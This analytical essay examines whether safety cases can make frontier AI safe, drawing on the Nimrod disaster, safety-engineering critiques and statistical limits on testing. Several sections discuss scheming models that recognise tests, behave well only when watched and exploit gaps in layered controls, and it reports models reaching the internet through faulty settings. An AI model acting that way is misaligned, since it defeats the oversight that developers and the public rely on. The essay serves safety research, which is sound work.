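A safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, was completed in March 2005 after nearly four years of work. Its writers concluded that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Some safety engineers who know this history see similar faults in the drafts for frontier AI. They are right about much of this, but a better method can't supply evidence that nobody yet knows how to collect.

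### How the Nimrod safety case failed

Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from design decisions and modifications made from the 1960s onwards, so the people who wrote the safety case could have found it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the accident.

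In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the Nimrod safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or without proper protection, including the fatal one. It never addressed the missing fire suppression, even though fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

Several people could have noticed. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review*. But the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, explains that most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the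 1970s and 1980s hadn't alarmed anyone either.

Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", documents that reassure people without reducing the danger. He found the same habits in other military safety cases. Consultants who had never seen an aircraft described its original design and ignored its age, and auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure but not whether the argument was good.

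Anthropic's February 2026 report counted bioweapon filters as protection while they were off for millions of chats. As with the Nimrod, the written argument described a system that differed from the one in use. Anthropic's argument from earlier models' clean records also resembles "safe anyway", though Anthropic did write its reasoning down.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases encourage failures of this kind. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her main criticisms. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that supports them and tend to ignore the rest, which is confirmation bias. They often begin once the design is finished, when it is too late to change much and the pressure to approve the system is greatest. They may also come to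 treat the document as the goal.

Leveson would rather have engineers follow a required process. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that people who must carry out fixed steps can't choose which information the regulator sees. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't then suffer badly from confirmation bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how people assess it.

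Those replies rest on personal experience, so they don't settle much. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

A required process also helps only if people know which steps make the product safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that British regulators turned to safety cases partly because fixed rules can lag behind a fast-changing industry. That reason applies strongly to frontier AI, where nobody could write a list of steps that would make a very capable model safe. Leveson's approach is better suited to simpler questions. For example, a daily check that the filters were on would have helped Anthropic more than a longer argument about why filters work.

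Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism and blame poor practice. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and says they should be short and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. Hawkins suggests a procedure in which every claim starts as a proposal. After adding each layer of the argument, the team asks what could make it false, and independent reviewers later ask the same. Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump that has three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The example is clear, but it doesn't show that the procedure makes people less biased, and no one could list a frontier model's hazards so briefly.

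### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and, most recently, the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. After sixty years of use, one might expect good evidence about whether safety cases work.

There is very little evidence that safety cases work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) found almost no serious research on whether the money and effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere. The main study of their effectiveness, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, are detailed anecdotes that are hard to compare.

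Evidence is lacking partly because the effects of safety cases are hard to measure. Accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and none would pay to develop the same aircraft twice so that researchers could compare methods. Most other safety practices have the same problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sketch a study that would compare a safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the standard paperwork for aircraft software by counting software-related safety incidents over five years. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar braking system but would reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground.

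If that is right, safety cases should help most with unfamiliar technology like frontier AI, but nobody appears to have tested this. The benefits may also depend on a demanding regulator, a criticism listed in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), but AI companies mostly approve their own safety arguments.

### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to

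In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan say that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. Researchers justified the idea by pointing to its use in aviation and nuclear power, so if they drop the techniques those industries rely on, they lose the justification too. This point is fair, but it would be stronger if there were good evidence that the techniques prevent accidents. The drafts have also helped find gaps in arguments about AI, and that benefit doesn't depend on how well safety cases work in aviation.

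Their main complaint is that most AI drafts start too late. In safety engineering, a team starts the safety case when it starts the design, and the case can change what the team builds. Most AI drafts start with a finished model, and their argument is that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they stayed in the air during tests.

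The incidents of summer 2026 support the safety engineers, since models caused trouble before anyone had decided to release them. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the critique, call for a safety case before training starts or continues. That satisfies part of the objection, but OpenAI hasn't shown that these cases change how it trains its models.

Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting one system's safety case into several, as Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had suggested doing for stages such as pretraining. This is risky because an assumption in one case may depend on a decision in another. For example, Anthropic's claim that its models can't hide their reasoning depended on whether training had penalised what the models wrote in that reasoning, and the company got this wrong more than once. But large systems need some division of labour, and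 Habli's own BIG argument has separate modules. Someone needs to write down the links between cases and check those links when either case changes.

A smaller complaint is that, in the cyber inability template, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence is a promise to watch for new attacks, which doesn't show that there won't be any. A developer who tried to write the missing argument would find this gap and have to weaken the claim.

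Hilton and colleagues also implied that arguments about a company's organisation and training matter mainly for less capable systems. But Feakins and colleagues suspect that a company needs a sound safety culture most when its systems are powerful and hard to understand. Faulty network settings and missed records played a large part in the 2026 incidents, which suggests that Feakins and colleagues are right.

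### Two meanings of "risk case"

Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and colleagues for reviving the risk case, which they say the Ministry of Defence and others had reviewed and rejected. Haddon-Cave had proposed the name to remind people that they were managing risk and shouldn't assume safety. Ministry of Defence guidance still uses "safety case".

But the two proposals share little besides the name. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace the safety case with a single document kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted to keep the safety case and have outside experts argue against it. We therefore can't infer from the ministry's decision to keep the old name whether an opposing argument would expose mistakes.

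Other safety engineers like the idea of an opposing argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, recommend "counter-cases" in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. These argue for the contrary claim, as a remedy for confirmation bias. Given what happened with the Nimrod, an opposing argument seems one of the better ideas in the AI drafts.

### From hazard to argument

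As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues work through two dangers. A model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning it only pretends to share its developer's aims. They begin with three definitions from an international standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

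The developer tries to remove each hazard. If it can't, it reduces the risk by changing how it builds or operates the model or by limiting the damage. It then records the residual risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

The analysis of weapons risk starts with the training data. A model can help with weapons because it has learned from texts about the relevant science, and the data is too vast for a developer to remove everything dangerous. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the example, the risk owner may then accept a side effect of training on human feedback, which is that the model has become more inclined to flatter its users.

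This approach makes the developer consider pretraining, which a test of the finished model doesn't. But flattery is a side effect, and the example doesn't estimate the residual risk that matters, which is that someone still gets the model to help with a weapon. Both protections also work by training the same model to refuse, so one jailbreak might defeat both.

For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer could treat what is left as residual risk, but it is hard to know how much is left. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tests before the training and 1 percent afterwards. The training may have removed nine tenths of the tendency, or the model may have learned to recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in those, while still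 misbehaving 10 percent of the time in real use. Over 100,000 real opportunities to misbehave, the model would take 1,000 bad actions in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

After the risk assessment comes the argument, which they draw in Goal Structuring Notation:

- Top goal: the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - The developer has controlled the risk from weapons capabilities.
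    - during development
    - during deployment
    - after deployment
  - The developer has controlled the risk from deceptive alignment.
    - during development
    - during deployment
    - after deployment

Evidence from published research, including work on filtering dangerous material out of training data, supports each of the lowest goals. The tree makes it easy to see if a developer has done nothing at one stage. It doesn't show whether the evidence is strong enough, and a case built from other people's research would still need results for the developer's own model.

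British safety law also limits how much a company must do to reduce a risk. The risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues note that a risk of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and they think this rule helps deal with that problem.

It helps less than they suggest. Suppose a disaster would kill 8 billion people, and a safety measure lowers its chance by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives on average. At an illustrative £2 million per life, the measure would be worth £16 billion. The rule gives a finite answer, but the developer would need to know whether the measure lowers the risk by one in a million, one in a thousand or not at all, and no current test could show which.

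### Doubts, guards and layers

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers develop something like an autopilot. In simplified form, they:

1. describe the environment it will work in
2. state what it must do
3. analyse what could cause harm
4. write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates
5. check that these requirements deal with all the hazards
6. specify how the system will work
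7. build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements
8. make the overall safety case

They say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7. The failures occur at step 5, often because of mistakes in the earlier steps. In the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the company hadn't dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the flight-control software. (This impressive record isn't clear evidence for safety cases, because Habli, Alexander and Hawkins count the standard paperwork for aircraft software as a rival method.)

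AI makes nearly every step harder. Engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model works, which complicates steps 6 and 7. A general-purpose model has no single environment or task, which complicates steps 1 to 5. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

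Their version of the safety case, Assurance 2.0, treats every doubt as a claim in its own right. Each defeater gets its own argument, and the case isn't finished until someone has refuted it or accepted it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the document, so a later reader with the same worry can see the answer. Evidence has to pass a test as well. One measure of its strength is

log [P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)]

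This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the discussion of scheming, and it is close to zero when a scheming model nearly always recognises the test.

Nobody can be sure they have listed every defeater. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find doubts about a published engineering project. The models found 40 possible defeaters, and from the overlap between their lists he roughly estimated a total of 70, though he cautioned against reading much into the figure. The models found the general type of the defeater he considered most important, but missed the specific one. Newer models would probably do better. He also worries that automation could replace the work that helps engineers understand their system, much as outsourcing did with the Nimrod.

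A developer needs to state how small a risk is and how confident the developer is in that figure. An engineer might be 95 percent confident that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think that red teaming and similar tests give very low confidence by comparison, and the statistics of testing make it hard to raise that confidence much.

They therefore want protection that doesn't depend on understanding the model, such as a "guard", a simple, well-tested device that keeps a complicated system within safe limits. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without tracking everything in its core. Bloomfield and Rushby examined AI safety frameworks in 2024, found that companies mostly relied on adjusting the model itself, and compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

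That description is out of date, because developers now use separate filters, monitors and sandboxes. A sandbox with no network connection is a guard in the engineers' sense. A filter that judges whether a conversation about viruses is dangerous has no simple measurement to rely on, such as temperature, and is often another AI model with weaknesses of its own. Extra layers still help, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume the layers fail independently, so the layers improve safety more than they improve confidence in how safe the system is.

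The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues places the AI model within a larger safety case. The top level covers whether using the system is ethically acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The next covers the whole system, including its operators, and the lowest covers the model. In one example, a monitor stops an AI component from sending sudden, extreme commands to a drone's propellers, so the drone can be safe even if the component sometimes isn't.

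This is sensible for a drone or a hospital. For the dangers of frontier models, Habli and colleagues refer to the early AI drafts, including Anthropic's sketches and Balesni and colleagues' draft on scheming, so any weakness in those drafts carries over into the larger argument.

### When the hazard can choose its moment

Most safety engineering deals with faults such as fuel leaks, which may be complicated but don't deliberately evade safety checks. A terrorist using an AI model tries to evade them, and so does a scheming model.

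Layers of defence can be much less effective against a scheming model than against random faults. Suppose three independent layers each stop 99 percent of faults. A random fault gets through all three once in a million times, so a plant with 1,000 faults a year can expect one disaster in 1,000 years. Now suppose a scheming model handles 10 million tasks a year, and all three layers have a gap in one task in a million. If the model can recognise those gaps, it has about ten opportunities a year. It can behave perfectly in all the other tasks, so the developer's records will show no faults.

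Feakins and colleagues criticise another writer for proposing a "national security safety case", because engineers have usually kept safety and security apart. Yet both examples in their own paper involve an opponent, and they analyse each with the steps they would use for a chemical leak. The AI drafts handle this better, because a control argument starts from the assumption that there is an opponent.

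Safety engineering has some tools for this. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "design basis threats", the worst attacks that a system must withstand, which engineers define much as they define the largest credible tsunami for a nuclear plant. Unlike the tsunami, the strongest attack a model could make may grow with every release. A developer would have to redefine the threat each time, using a red team that might be less skilled than the model.

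The difference would matter less if researchers learned to train models that reliably don't become adversaries. Engineers could then treat a model's remaining mistakes more like ordinary faults. A safety case that relied on this would first have to show that the training had worked.

### What a better method would repair

| Problem | Would better method repair it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
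| Anthropic's report relied on filters that were off in some chats | Yes, if the people running the systems checked each claim | Ordinary human error |
| Faulty settings let models reach the internet during tests and training | Mostly, through hazard analysis and independent checks beforehand | Routes that nobody thought of |
| Anthropic's staff survey couldn't support a rating of "very low" | Yes, if someone outside the team had challenged its design | Staff might still misjudge the model |
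| The misuse calculation depends on how many people attempt an attack | Partly, because the doubt would be on record | Nobody knows the number |
| Models recognise tests | No | Tests that work anyway, or reliable evidence from a model's internals |
| Detectors of scheming have only artificial examples to learn from | No | Researchers have no confirmed natural schemer to study |

Other industries already had methods that could have prevented the first three problems. Those problems were also among those that did the most visible damage in 2026, so AI companies have good reason to hire safety engineers and listen to them.

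The last two depend on research into AI, and a company could follow every recommendation from Haddon-Cave to Feakins without solving them. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, though, it would have to include them in the safety case. If it couldn't rule out that its model had recognised the tests, a named person would have to accept that risk before the model went into use.

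## Whether any evidence could be strong enough

Good engineering practice helps a developer organise its evidence, but the evidence must also be strong enough to support the claim. If an AI system could kill billions of people, the developer would need to show that the risk is very low, perhaps a fraction of one percent. Researchers call a safety case that shows this a high-assurance safety case.

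Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI companies probably won't manage to make a sound safety case before they build AI that needs one. His argument is mainly about time, but engineers working on aircraft software had already found a limit on what testing can show, and extra time does little to remove it.

### A limit of 0.25 percent

Greenblatt is considering AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely. The company that builds it would have to show that its AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) of less than 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime. That limit includes risk from indirect routes, such as a foreign government stealing the weights.

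Greenblatt chose 0.25 percent as roughly the level of risk at which a company under no outside pressure could reasonably go ahead without delaying further. Delay could also mean more deaths, since about 0.7 percent of people die each year and advanced AI might save some of them. He is also sympathetic to a looser limit of 1 percent. Even a 0.25 percent risk amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths, based on his guess that an AI catastrophe of this kind would kill a bit less than half of all people on average.

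If a company builds such AI within four years, Greenblatt puts the chance of a successful high-assurance case below 20 percent. One obstacle is theft of the model's weights. He thinks the company would very likely need the research organisation RAND's security level 5, which is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. He doubts any company will reach that level in four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity. Weaker security might be enough if a government could train its own model as cheaply and quickly as it could steal one.

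The other obstacle is scheming. Suppose that the model's architecture, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and the model's own behaviour all point towards safety. Greenblatt gives this about a 15 percent chance, and says he might then lower his estimate that the model is scheming to about 3 percent. The developer would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of

3% ÷ 0.25% = 12

Bayes' rule works with odds, so the factor is (3/97) ÷ (0.25/99.75), or about 12.3. Greenblatt says 13 to 1. The developer could look for more evidence that the model isn't scheming, or show that its controls would stop 11 out of 12 schemers from causing a catastrophe.

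He thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that controls cannot reduce the risk even tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.3 percent, which is still slightly too high. If the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9 percent. This calculation also allots the whole risk limit to scheming. If the developer reserved half the limit for theft and for insiders who might use the AI to seize power, it would need a 24-fold reduction.

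These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the answer depends heavily on them. Greenblatt says that other well-regarded experts might be two to four times more optimistic about scheming. If the estimate after favourable evidence were 0.75 percent instead of 3 percent, a fourfold reduction would be more than enough, and he thinks a reduction of that size has about a 75 percent chance of being feasible. Nobody has a measurement that could settle a disagreement this large, which is a problem for a safety case because the developer has to convince people who start from the less optimistic estimate.

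Greenblatt also distinguishes between a model being safe and its developer being able to show that it is. If eight of ten models like this would be harmless, but nobody could tell which, the developer of a harmless one would still have to report a 20 percent risk.

None of this shows that a high-assurance case is impossible in principle. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely, but not impossible, that researchers will fully reverse-engineer a model within four years. He also expects AI that surpasses top experts to speed up safety research so much that cases for later systems may become feasible. If researchers had 15 or 20 years to work on the problem first, the same calculation could give a quite different result.

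### What a clean test record can show

The limit on testing applies to any system that people judge by watching it work. If each test has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but the tests alone don't justify a lower figure.

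For example, if a model misbehaved in none of 3,000 honeypot tests, the results would put its rate of misbehaviour below one in 1,000. If it then met a million similar opportunities in real use, it could misbehave up to 1,000 times without contradicting those results.

The second example starts from Greenblatt's limit. Suppose that a model will make N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic, and the total risk must stay below 0.25 percent. The risk per decision then has to be below 0.0025/N, so the developer needs

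n = 3 ÷ (0.0025/N) = 1,200 × N

clean tests. A million such decisions would take 1.2 billion tests. Whatever the number of decisions, the tests have to outnumber them 1,200 to one.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered aircraft software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Someone testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

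AI companies have one advantage in that they can run huge numbers of copies quickly. Butler and Finelli describe a similar exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the aircraft standard in 16 days. But the testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. A tester can see at once whether a model has copied its weights to an outside server, but an expert might need a week to check whether it has subtly spoiled a research project, and nobody could repeat that check 1.2 billion times.

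Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question through Bayes' rule. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failure, should give it a probability of

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t. After one clean year, the chance of another is only 50 percent. To be 99.75 percent confident about the next year, this observer would need 399 clean years.

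Real observers know more than this one, but Littlewood and Strigini found that most of their confidence has to come from that prior knowledge. In one of their examples, engineers want to believe that a system will probably run for a million hours, and are prepared to test it for 1,000. The test is so short that they essentially have to believe this before they start. Similarly, Greenblatt expects estimates of the risk from scheming to depend heavily on what people thought before they saw the evidence.

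A developer might point to its training method instead. If the method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good models in a row give 92 percent. Reaching 99.75 percent would take 398, and the figure would hold only if the next model resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic's argument from its earlier models' clean records can therefore support a modest claim about the next model, but not one close to Greenblatt's limit unless there are other strong reasons to trust the training.

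### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are like a random sample of the situations the model will be used in. Suppose the tests resemble only 999 of every 1,000 real situations. A million tests without a failure would show that the model fails in at most about three in a million of the situations they resemble. It could still fail every time in the others, so its overall failure rate could be one in 1,000. Another million tests of the same kind wouldn't lower that figure.

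With ordinary software, the missing situations are an accident, but a scheming model that recognises tests could choose to misbehave only in those.

The bound also stops applying when the developer changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing one fault may introduce a worse one, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence from before the repair. The developer in the draft about misuse updated its assistant and filters every 24 hours, so a strict statistician would restart the count every day.

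### Adding up different kinds of evidence

A developer could combine tests with evidence from the model's internals, its training and its record in use. If these lines of evidence are independent, their strengths multiply, so several moderate ones can make a strong case.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being a schemer and is given three checks. An honest model always passes each check, while a schemer passes each one time in five. If the checks are independent, a schemer passes all three one time in 125. A model that passes all three then has a 0.2 percent chance of being a schemer, which is within Greenblatt's limit.

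Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the checks share a flaw that lets every schemer through, perhaps because researchers developed all three on the same artificial examples of misaligned models. The chance of scheming after three passes is then 2.6 percent, and adding more checks with the same flaw can't bring it below 2.4 percent. To stay within the limit with three checks, the developer would have to show that the chance of a shared flaw is below about 0.2 percent, which is about as hard as the original problem.

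Software engineers once hoped to get round the limits of testing in much this way. Separate teams would write several versions of a program, and the computer would take a majority vote. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes the best-known experiment, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, and people who work separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

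Testing also cannot easily show that two safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

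Different kinds of evidence still help, and Knight and Leveson's result doesn't show that every combination fails together. A sandbox with no network connection and a detector that reads a model's internals have little in common, so one flaw is less likely to defeat both. But Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with a good development process and a long clean test record, and concluded that the combination would not raise confidence dramatically. Their result should make a developer wary of simply multiplying its numbers together.

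### Accepting more risk

Accepting a higher limit would also make the problem easier. The table starts from Greenblatt's favourable scenario, in which the chance of scheming is already down to 3 percent.

| Limit for one company | Further reduction needed | Clean tests per real decision | Total risk if five companies each reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 12-fold | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 3-fold | 300 | 4.9% |
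| 5% | None | 60 | 23% |

*The last column assumes that the companies' risks are independent.*

At a 5 percent risk threshold, the favourable evidence would be enough to deal with scheming. Greenblatt agrees that such cases are more feasible, but thinks they would probably still need security level 5. In an online discussion, a reply to another participant's doubts about safety cases said that a developer could probably get the risk down to between 1 and 5 percent, even for very powerful models whose workings nobody understands. The evidence would include experiments on many deliberately misaligned models, detectors that run while the model is in use, and strict controls. The reply called this level of risk "horrifying" and suggested it might be worth accepting only in circumstances such as an impending war.

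A sound case for a 5 percent limit would be useful, and people could compare the developer's model with a riskier one. But it would show only that the risk is no more than 5 percent, which few people would call safe. The last column shows a further problem. Greenblatt thinks the 0.25 percent should be a limit for the whole industry, shared among companies, because a limit for each company allows more total risk as more companies join.

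### Asking less of the model

Restricting what the model does seems more promising. A developer might use it only to answer 1,000 questions a year about the design of one kind of machine. By the earlier formula, justifying a year's use would take 1.2 million clean tests, which is a lot but not absurd. The developer could also make the tests resemble the real questions, because it would know roughly what people would ask.

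This is closer to how aviation works. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They also say engineers can't reach the reliability a critical system needs by trying harder with the methods that produce everyday reliability. A narrow use allows a different method, because the developer can specify what an acceptable answer looks like and use a guard to block everything else.

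But a safety case for the machine-design assistant covers only that assistant. A thief, or an employee with access, could use the same weights for other things. AI companies also want their best models for research, where the tasks are varied and the answers are hard to check. Greenblatt's argument concerns AI whose value comes entirely from doing nearly everything. Narrow uses may well give the first convincing safety cases for powerful models, but a company that relied on them would have to turn down a good deal of profitable work.

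### Proving that the software around a model works

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to test, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to it. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains the method. The libraries already had tests that feed them large numbers of inputs. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements of what should never happen and wrote proofs for 239 points where a program can call the libraries. A separate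 program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, fixed them, and proved the fixed versions correct. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing could easily run for years without producing that combination.

This could help with both of Greenblatt's obstacles. Attackers trying to steal a model's weights often need to exploit a software bug, and so does a model trying to escape its sandbox. Developers also don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects a faulty proof whatever the intentions of the model that wrote it. Few other kinds of AI-generated safety evidence have this advantage.

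But Anthropic cautions that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, RBC-Ukraine reports. So far they apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor (RISC-V), in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Someone also has to check that the statements Claude proved are the ones that matter, because a careless or scheming model could write a statement that was true and easy to prove but left out the dangerous case.

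In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described the more basic difficulty that a proof concerns a formal description of a system, which may differ from the real system. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The new results suggest that some now do, but a data centre is a much larger problem. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got online through a flaw in network settings, which a proof about a library's code would not have covered. Proofs about software also don't stop a government from bribing an employee.

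To prove that a model isn't scheming, researchers would first need to define scheming mathematically, and nobody has written a definition that a proof checker could use. Proofs can therefore strengthen a control argument considerably, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the model's intentions.

### Having AI do the safety research

If the main obstacle is time, AI systems might remove it by doing the research faster. Greenblatt estimated the gain by optimistically assuming one year with AI that speeds up research work threefold and another with AI that speeds it up tenfold. He then halved the total to account for delays and the difficulty of accelerating safety work, which left the equivalent of about six extra years. Five of those years come from the more capable AI, which might be scheming, so the developer would first need a safety case showing that this AI wouldn't sabotage the research.

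AI systems have since made progress on some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Each of those failures was measurable, so the agents could try an idea and see whether the score improved. Scheming has no such score, so someone has to judge whether a proposal is sound before results can show it.

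Models have so far been poor at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. If each pair counted once, a model that guessed at random would reach 60 percent about one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with newer models, which scored near chance or, in Astra's case, below it.

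The test is small and covers only one kind of judgement, and even the experts would evidently disagree about many of the pairs. Still, models that are good at producing research but bad at judging it would leave people with far more proposals than they could check. Adding this research to a developer's safety case would give little more reason to believe the case.

Clymer describes a way to delegate the judging to AI as well. People start with an AI system they trust on a limited range of tasks, after testing it on similar ones. If those tasks include developing and assessing a slightly more capable system, the first system can judge whether the second can be trusted, the second can judge a third, and so on up to superintelligence. People would not need to understand the final system themselves.

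The risk builds up along the chain. If each system's assurance is right 99 percent of the time, ten in a row will all be right about 90 percent of the time. To keep the total risk below 0.25 percent, each of the ten would have to be right about 99.975 percent of the time. The first assurance also depends on human tests of a model that might be faking. Clymer thinks that, with a couple of years of careful research, the argument could give more than 90 or perhaps 95 percent confidence, but not as much as the danger requires.

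### What researchers expect

Clymer made this argument in reply to a small survey about safety cases, which also covered whether convincing ones will arrive before AI can cause a catastrophe. The survey's author emailed researchers working on safety cases and thanks two for replying, Clymer and an anonymous researcher. The other views in the survey come from published work.

| Source | Will convincing cases arrive in time? |
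|---|---|
| Clymer, by email | Yes for chemical and biological misuse of current models. For extinction-level risks from dramatically superhuman AI, not with high assurance for at least five years |
| Greenblatt, from his 2025 argument | Unlikely if AI surpasses top experts within four years |
| Buhl and colleagues, from a published paper | Rudimentary cases are already feasible, but cases for future systems will probably need significant research breakthroughs |
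| Anonymous expert, by email | The survey prints no answer to this question |

The survey's summary that experts agree rests on one person's direct answer to this question and two views that were already in print. The three do agree, and people who work on safety cases might, if anything, be expected to be optimistic about them. But the survey can't show how common the view is.

Clymer is optimistic about misuse because Anthropic's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attacks by skilled testers. That is good evidence that the safeguards work when they are running, but Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off in some chats.

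His reason for pessimism about superhuman AI would hold even if researchers agreed on a method. Engineers usually learn how far to trust a method by using it many times and seeing where it fails. Nobody can do that with AI capable of taking over the world, because people might not survive the first failure.

### How much time is left

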